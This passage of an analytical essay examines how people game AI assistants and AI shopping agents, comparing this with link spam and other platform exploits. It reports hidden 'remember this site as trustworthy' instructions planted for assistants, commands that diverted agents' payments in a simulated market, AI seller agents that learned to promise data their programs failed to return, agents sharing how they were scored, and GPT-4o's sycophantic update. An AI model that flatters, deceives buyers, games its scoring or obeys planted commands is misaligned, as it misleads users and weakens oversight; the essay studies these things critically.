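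These results show that AI assistants chose sources poorly, but not necessarily that anyone manipulated the assistants. A scammer may have built a fake shop to attract people from ordinary search engines or social media, without considering AI assistants. Some assistants made up regional shops for brands that had none. Risky addresses appeared in 16% of answers to questions about regional sites and international delivery. The rate for small brands was about twice that for well-known ones, perhaps because fewer reliable pages mention small brands' real shops.

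Netcraft's *Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI Summaries* used a narrower definition. In June 2026 the company, which helps businesses fight online fraud, asked four assistants how to reach the websites of large banks and retailers. It found links to malicious sites in 1.7% of 2,905 answers. In one case, the first link from Copilot led to a fake login page for the American bank Wells Fargo. Netcraft sees its results as evidence that scammers can exploit generative engine optimization, but finding a malicious page in an answer does not show that its owner wrote it for AI assistants.

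It is also unclear whether scammers meant to influence ChatGPT in the case of Russell & Bromley, a British shoe and handbag retailer. The company went into administration in January 2026 and no longer had an official website, but shoppers kept looking for one. ChatGPT gave some of them links to copies of the old shop, which took payments and delivered nothing, according to TechSpot's *PSA* (2026). Ask Silver, the scam-checking service that found the links, suggested that someone might have "poisoned" ChatGPT's sources. But a search for a closed shop may return little except copies, so ChatGPT could have linked to them even if nobody had tried to influence it.

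### The visibility business

Intermediaries now sell places in AI answers, much as others sold links and reviews. Il Post reports that one company, RedRover, offers to post content in bulk through thousands of social media accounts. Some websites have a button for having an AI assistant summarise the page, and some of these buttons also give the assistant a hidden instruction to remember the site as a trustworthy source.

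Companies also publish lists that rank their own products first. Shopify, which provides software for online shops, has published at least 60 lists of the best e-commerce services with itself at the top. ClickUp, which makes project management software, has published almost 300 lists in its field. Assistants seem to cite lists often, perhaps because a list directly answers the question "what is the best?"

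Claims about these lists can become exaggerated as people repeat them. Germain said in his interview that in about 44% of cases, ChatGPT cites a company's own list with its product in first place. Il Post, citing a study by Ahrefs, reports that lists of the best products, whoever publishes them, make up about 44% of the pages that assistants cite. If Germain's figure comes from the same study, it also includes lists by magazines and independent reviewers.

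Claims of success need even more care. Zhang and colleagues note that marketers rely on anecdotes and case studies to show that optimization raises clients' profits. Like the fan clubs' tutorials, a case study may describe a success that happened by chance. Suppose an assistant mentions a brand in 30% of its answers, and an agency checks one answer before its work and one after. Even if the work achieved nothing, there is a 21% chance (0.7 × 0.3) that the brand will be missing from the first answer and present in the second.

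### Rules and removals

Google reworded its spam policies on 15 May 2026 to state that they also cover AI answers in its search engine. Its definition of spam now includes "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search", and offenders may rank lower or disappear from its results. PPC Land (2026) points out that the change clarified existing rules rather than adding new ones. The policies do not cover other companies' assistants, but a page that Google demotes could also become harder to find for any assistant that relies on Google's results.

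This rule is difficult to apply to a company that puts itself first in a list. The company may be trying to manipulate AI answers, but it may also believe that its product is the best, and advertisers have always praised their own products. Hidden instructions are a clearer violation because their only purpose is to manipulate AI answers.

OpenAI removed the fraudulent shops from its search index after the Russell & Bromley report, according to Gadget Review's *ChatGPT Shopping Results Are Being Hijacked by Scammers*. This protects shoppers from those addresses, but a scammer can copy the same shop to a new address. Google and OpenAI told Germain that they were already working on the problem he had exposed. He had also invented a ranking of traffic police officers by hula-hoop skill. When his interviewer searched for it while talking to him, Google's AI summary still presented the officers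 as real.

On Reddit, the known response came from moderators, who banned new discussions of the two subjects in r/biohackers. The ban applies to honest users as well as sellers, and sellers can move to another forum. Assistants could instead ignore all pages written by users. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, this blocked the manipulation but made the reports worse, because such pages also contain useful experience that appears nowhere else.

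There is some evidence of progress. Between two rounds of Podqi's test in September, the share of risky answers fell from 12% to 7%. The companies may have improved their filters, but two rounds are too few to rule out ordinary changes in search results. Netcraft cites a Fudan University study in which search engines with language models filtered out 99.78% of traditional search spam. Methods designed for AI doubled the rate at which manipulated content reached the answers, but a very low rate may still be low after doubling, so this does not show that the filters failed.

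*The Proof*, by the marketing agency Seer Interactive, reports that ChatGPT 5.5 stopped searching for phrases such as "top GEO agencies" and began searching for particular companies by name. This may be another defence, since it would bypass many lists in which companies rank themselves first, but it would also favour brands already in the model's training data. Seer had advised its clients against such lists, so it had an interest in seeing them fail, and OpenAI has not confirmed the purpose of the change.

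### How this differs from link spam

Google showed about ten results on a page and some people clicked further down, so a site that bought links could profit from fifth place. An AI answer may name only three products, or one, so those it names can gain more, while a product that just misses the answer may gain nothing.

The winners also change more often. Fractl found that about half of the recommended brands changed when it asked the same question twice. Seer Interactive's *Can a prompt undo years brand building?* cites an analysis in which only 2.3% of citations stayed the same over three runs. But when Kong and colleagues gave ChatGPT the same six pages twice, it chose the same winner for 80% of brands. Much of the variation in ordinary use therefore probably comes from which pages the search returns rather than how the model ranks them.

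This variation makes it harder for a manipulator to learn what works. A site owner who bought links could follow a page's position from day to day. If a change to a page raises the chance of a recommendation from 30% to 40%, a manipulator needs about 350 runs before the change and 350 after it for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A manipulator can practice on another model, as CORE does, but text that works on that model may not work on the target. DeepSeek, a Chinese model that received the same text directly, picked the same winner as ChatGPT for 66% of the invented brands, whereas Claude did so for only 9%.

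Readers may also be less suspicious of an AI answer. A search result shows the address of the website making the claim, so someone who finds a journalist's boast on that journalist's own site can discount it. An assistant may repeat the boast in its own words, and Germain says that people rarely click on the sources. There is little direct evidence of how this affects purchases. Seer interviewed 28 people as they used AI to choose products, and reported that one session halved the number considering the appliance brand GE. In a group this small, a few people changing their minds could produce that result, and the interviews did not test whether anyone had manipulated the answers.

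## Does the record of older platforms carry over to AI?

Search engines, credit scores, online marketplaces and ride-hailing apps all ended up in a long contest with some of their users. Expecting the same of AI systems is an argument by analogy, which is only as good as the similarities behind it. The argument has four premises:

1. Where an algorithm's decisions carry stakes, some users search for exploits.
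2. Exploits that work for one person alone spread faster than patches.
3. Platforms make gaming costlier but rarely end it.
4. AI systems share the features that made this so.

If all of this is true, people will keep finding and sharing ways to game AI systems, and developers will contain the problem without getting rid of it.

### Do users search for exploits?

Researchers and journalists mostly study algorithms that people have already gamed, so the famous cases are a biased sample. Suppose companies run 100 scoring algorithms, users seriously game 20 of them, and reporters write about only 15 of those 20. A reader of the reports would find gaming in every case, just as they would if users had gamed all 100. The record is therefore much better evidence of how gaming develops once it starts than of how often it happens.

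Most users don't game algorithms, even where gaming is known to happen. In the American tax-credit study, fewer than one in ten claimants with children used the exploit, even in Chicago. Cofone and Strandburg argue that people can rarely game decision algorithms. They consider how closely a proxy tracks the quality it stands for, how easily people can alter the proxy, and whether altering it leads to wrong decisions. Patients can hardly alter the X-ray that an AI system reads, but applicants can easily rewrite a cover letter. Gaming should therefore be concentrated in AI systems that judge what people write about themselves or their products.

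But the premise requires only that a few people search for exploits and many others can copy them. If one user in 100,000 searches seriously, a chatbot with 100 million users has 1,000 people looking for exploits, while a scoring scheme with 10,000 members probably has none. Shen and colleagues, who collected jailbreaks in 2023, found that just 28 accounts kept revising them for more than 100 days. So although the biased sample is a good reason to doubt that users game most algorithms, it is a weaker reason to doubt that they will game the most popular AI products.

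### Do exploits outrun patches?

The cases with known dates seem to show that exploits spread faster than platforms fix them. Suspicious pandemic loans became common in Cook County, which includes Chicago, within about three months, and the programme stayed open for another eleven. But this pattern comes partly from how researchers choose cases. If a platform ends an exploit on its first day, the exploit never reaches wide use and nobody records how long the patch took.

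Some platforms patched exploits quickly. Chase fixed its cheque problem within days, and Amazon seems to have dealt with the phones in trees within days of a news report. In both cases the company knew about the exploit and had a simple remedy. Bought links lasted for a decade because Google could not easily tell them from honest ones. The cases therefore support a narrower premise, that an exploit can spread widely before the platform patches it if the platform has not noticed it or cannot remove it without hurting honest users.

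### Can a platform end gaming?

Some exploits did end. Google stopped the well-known Google bombs, and stuffing a page with keywords now makes it less visible in AI answers. But ending one exploit did not end gaming, since site owners who gave up keyword stuffing could turn to links.

Platforms also have a reason to stop short of eliminating gaming. A lender that raises its cut-off makes qualified applicants do more to get approved, and a stricter jailbreak filter refuses more harmless requests. At some point, the next measure hurts honest users more than it helps the platform. This trade-off does not depend on the technology, so it is the part of the record most likely to carry over to AI.

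The best counterexample so far is Anthropic's set of filters for chemical and biological questions. In February 2026, the company knew of no public universal jailbreak for them. But the filters cover a few subjects where a single harmful answer could do enormous damage, so Anthropic can justify refusing some honest users, while a shop that turned away customers as readily would lose business.

### Are AI systems similar enough?

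An AI assistant relies on proxies, as PageRank did, and people can compare notes about its answers. But a language model has no published formula with a weight for each feature, and its answer can change from one attempt to the next. These differences might make an assistant much harder to game than a credit score.

In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) show that a model's average response is still easy to measure. They gave seven language models a choice between two products with the same price, rating and specifications, and added a sentence to one description, such as a claim that it was a best-seller. They then raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. In 113,472 trials, six kinds of added text each won at least 95% of choices at equal prices, but the price increase needed to offset them ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%.

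A true claim about sales gives the shopper useful information, so responding to it is not always a mistake. But a seller could exploit the same response by lying, and can now estimate how much the lie would gain. The lack of a visible formula therefore offers limited protection against gaming.

### What could speed gaming up

Many exploits for AI systems are plain text. A Gojek driver who wanted to fake a location needed an app and instructions for hiding it, whereas a chat user only needs to paste a paragraph. This difference also affects companies that sell help with gaming. *From threat to opportunity*, by Sax and Wang, describes "gaming-the-system-as-a-service", in which companies combine such help with a promise of transparency about the algorithm. A customer who buys a text exploit can easily give it away, but if developers patch often, sellers could charge for a steady supply of new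 ones.

Another difference is that many products run on the same few models. When many organisations rely on one algorithm, researchers call it algorithmic monoculture, by analogy with farming a single crop. Kleinberg and Raghavan, in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), showed that monoculture can lower the overall quality of decisions even if the shared algorithm is more accurate than the ones it replaces. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) extends the idea to algorithms that share components, and notes that many employers buy hiring software from outside vendors.

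Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that a shared algorithm does not always encourage gaming, even though it gives everyone the same target. Suppose five firms use five different algorithms to score applicants. A trick adds 10 points on one algorithm and nothing on the others, while learning a new skill adds 4 points on all of them. If every firm adopts the algorithm that the trick works on, the trick is worth 10 points everywhere. If every firm uses the average of the five scores, the trick is worth 2 points and the skill is worth 4. Both arrangements are monocultures, but only the first rewards the trick more than the skill. Using five separate algorithms may not prevent gaming, since an applicant might do best by gaming just one firm's algorithm.

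Averaging works only if the algorithms have different weaknesses. If the trick also added 8 points on each of the other four, it would raise the average by 8.4 points. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models tend to make the same mistakes, and *Monocultural Biases* (2026) cites research that traces some of the similarity between models to training on human ratings.

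Deliberate exploits seem to transfer less reliably between models. Product text tuned using ChatGPT's rankings failed with Claude, and Buecheler and colleagues found that different models responded to different claims. The greater risk therefore probably comes from many products using the same model, rather than from similarity between rival models.

AI can also search for what an algorithm rewards. A program can test thousands of versions of a product description and keep the best, where a person might test ten. AI agents may pool what they learn, too. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that in August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research found that agents had shared information about how they were scored.

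### When users' approval trains the model

Users can also change an AI model itself through their feedback. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, reinforced their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this probably happened. During training, the model writes answers, several signals rate them, and highly rated kinds of answers become more likely. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Together with other changes, this weakened the main signal, which had limited sycophancy.

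A small increase in the weight given to approval can make a flattering answer outscore an honest one. Suppose the honest answer scores 8 for quality and 5 for approval, while the flattering one scores 6 for quality and 9 for approval.

| Weight on approval | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7.4 | 6.6 |
| 40% | 6.8 | 7.2 |

OpenAI's tests before the release did not reveal the problem, because the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead with the release.

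These users clicked on answers they liked without trying to game ChatGPT, much as employers on a freelancing platform gave five stars out of kindness, and training used their approval as a proxy for quality. The episode is weak evidence about the effect of the feedback buttons alone, since OpenAI changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment. But it shows that feedback can shift a model's behaviour for everyone. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) found in experiments that even a single ordinary user could deliberately cause such a shift with their votes.

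### What could slow gaming down

The same episode shows how quickly a developer can act. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Lenders, by contrast, could take years to adopt a new credit score. But OpenAI had a good earlier version to return to, which a developer won't have if every model it has released shares the same weakness.

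Updates can also end an exploit by accident. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) tested AI shoppers before and after Google replaced a preview of its Gemini 2.5 Flash model with the official release. The preview favoured products in the bottom row of a page, and the release favoured the top row. A seller who had learned the old preference would have had to start again, but could then exploit the new one.

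AI developers may also see more of each attempt than older platforms did. Amazon had records of every order but could not see the Facebook messages and PayPal refunds behind a fake review. When someone tries to jailbreak a chatbot, the company that runs it receives the whole attempt, including the failures. If thousands of people paste the same paragraph, the company can find it in its logs. Logs are less useful when the exploit is on a web page, because the assistant's operator cannot see how the page's owner tested it. People can also download an open-weight model and experiment on it privately.

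The most important difference may be that a language model can sometimes recognise manipulation. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua et al., 2025) tested this in a simulated market built at Microsoft. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses, all represented by AI agents. Each customer wanted up to three items, such as dishes from a Mexican restaurant, and one or two extras, such as outdoor seating. The customers' agents searched for businesses, exchanged messages with them, received offers and paid.

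Some businesses used fake awards, invented reviews, scare stories about competitors or direct commands to the customer's agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted all of these almost completely, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most. The older GPT-4o and two small open models were much easier to manipulate, and commands often diverted all of these models' payments to the dishonest business.

This is encouraging, but the manipulation was crude. One restaurant, for example, claimed in capital letters to have more than 50,000 satisfied customers. A plausible false claim in ordinary words has far fewer signs of manipulation for a model to detect.

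### AI shoppers and the sellers who study them

In the Microsoft simulation, a business could win customers without deceiving anyone by replying first. Agents chose the first offer 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the type of business, and rarely chose the third. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage at 10 to 30 times, although it was only 4.5 times when GPT-4.1 hired contractors. Businesses in such a market would gain more by speeding up their software than by improving what they sell. A marketplace could remove the reward for speed by collecting several offers and delivering them together.

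Allouah and colleagues looked more closely at what AI shoppers choose. They built an imitation online shop that displayed eight products in two rows, then randomly changed the products' positions, prices, ratings, numbers of reviews and labels. The shoppers were Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Suppose a product starts with a 10% chance of selection:

| Change to the product | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
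|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Rating 0.1 stars higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| "Overall Pick" label | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |

Position also mattered a great deal, and telling the models to ignore it made little difference. The ratings result is more worrying because sellers already know how to buy reviews. On Amazon, fake-review campaigns raised the average new rating by about 0.2 stars. Allouah and colleagues did not compare the models with human shoppers, so their results do not show that AI shoppers are easier to influence than people. But exploits from older platforms could clearly still work on AI shoppers.

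In another test, an AI model rewrote one product's description in each of eight categories. The model was given data on how often each product sold and told not to invent features or add irrelevant keywords. The rewritten product's market share rose by an average of 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points, depending on the shopper. The change was statistically significant in only six of the 24 combinations of product and shopper, but one phone case gained 23.6 points. Some of the gain may not be gaming, because some rewrites may have described the product more clearly.

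The businesses in the Microsoft simulation did not learn from earlier sales, but *Toolflation* (Tang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) let sellers adapt over many rounds. The researchers chose ten real programs advertised as collecting data from Amazon and ten advertised as doing the same for Instagram. They tested every program on 360 questions, so they knew which programs could answer them. Buyer agents running on Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol then chose a program for each question based only on the programs' descriptions.

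Each program had an AI seller that could see a sample of the program's real output, every competing description and the number of buyers each program had attracted. Its instructions were simply to get chosen more often, and did not mention honesty or exaggeration. The sellers could rewrite their descriptions before each of 19 rounds. All five seller models began to promise data that their programs usually failed to return. In most cases, the best program lost customers:

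| Model writing the descriptions | Best program's share, Amazon | Best program's share, Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| None (original descriptions) | about 63% | about 80% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70% | 75% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 49% | 65% |
| Grok 4.6 | 47% | 43% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 21% | 86% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 11% | 16% |

With four of the seller models, buyers mostly moved to other good programs and still got their answers. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, sellers copied one another until the descriptions were nearly the same, and buyers usually took whichever program came first in the list. Their success rate fell from 77% to 40% on Instagram and from 89% to about 30% on Amazon, where choosing at random would have achieved 28%. Both buyer models were newer than those in the Microsoft simulation, but neither could tell a plausible false description from a true one.

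The buyers could not see reviews, usage figures or sellers' names, and could not remember which programs had failed them. A real market would probably punish the worst liars sooner. The results also depended heavily on instructions. In a shorter test on Amazon, adding one sentence that told the Gemini sellers to claim only what their programs returned kept the exaggeration mild. But the seller writes those instructions and may prefer to leave that sentence out. Tang and colleagues suggest that the marketplace publish what each program actually returned, which would give buyers a better guide than the seller's claims.

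People may not notice when their AI agent negotiates badly. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents represented both buyers and sellers as 69 employees traded their belongings, and made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. In parallel runs, Anthropic secretly gave some people a weaker model. The stronger model sold the same item for $2.68 more on average and bought it for $2.45 less, when the median price was $12. Yet people rated the two models' deals as equally fair.

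This experiment measured bargaining skill rather than gaming, and its participants were colleagues trading for fun. But several older exploits came to light because someone noticed them, as when drivers complained about phones in trees. If people cannot tell that their agent has made a bad deal, platforms and outside researchers will themselves have to look for gaming.

### Five predictions from December 2026

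The record supports expecting a continuing contest over AI systems, but it says less about its speed, since both sides can now move faster. These predictions test the analogy:

1. At least one leading AI developer will report during 2027 that outsiders have found a new universal jailbreak for one of its current models. This rests on Anthropic's filters, which made such jailbreaks rarer without ending them. The prediction fails if no developer has reported one by 31 December 2027.

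2. By the same date, Google's spam policies will name at least one specific tactic aimed at AI answers. In March 2024 Google named mass-produced pages and rented reputations after both had become established, and in May 2026 it added only a general phrase about manipulating AI responses. The prediction fails if the policies still contain nothing more specific.

3. AI-written descriptions will still move AI shoppers. If researchers repeat the experiment by Allouah and colleagues with models released in 2027, a single rewrite will significantly raise a product's share in at least 10% of combinations, compared with 25% in 2025. A repeat published by 30 June 2028 with a lower figure would refute this.

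4. No single method of rewriting product text will come first on every assistant in any comparison published during 2027 that covers at least four companies' assistants. The basis is the text that won on ChatGPT but failed with Claude. One method that leads on all of them would refute the prediction and strengthen the worry about monoculture.

5. By 31 December 2027, another major developer, or OpenAI again, will publicly withdraw a model update because it pleased users at the expense of honesty or accuracy. This rests on the GPT-4o update of April 2025, and fails if no developer announces such a withdrawal. It is the least certain of the five, because OpenAI has since said that it will test for sycophancy before releasing a model.
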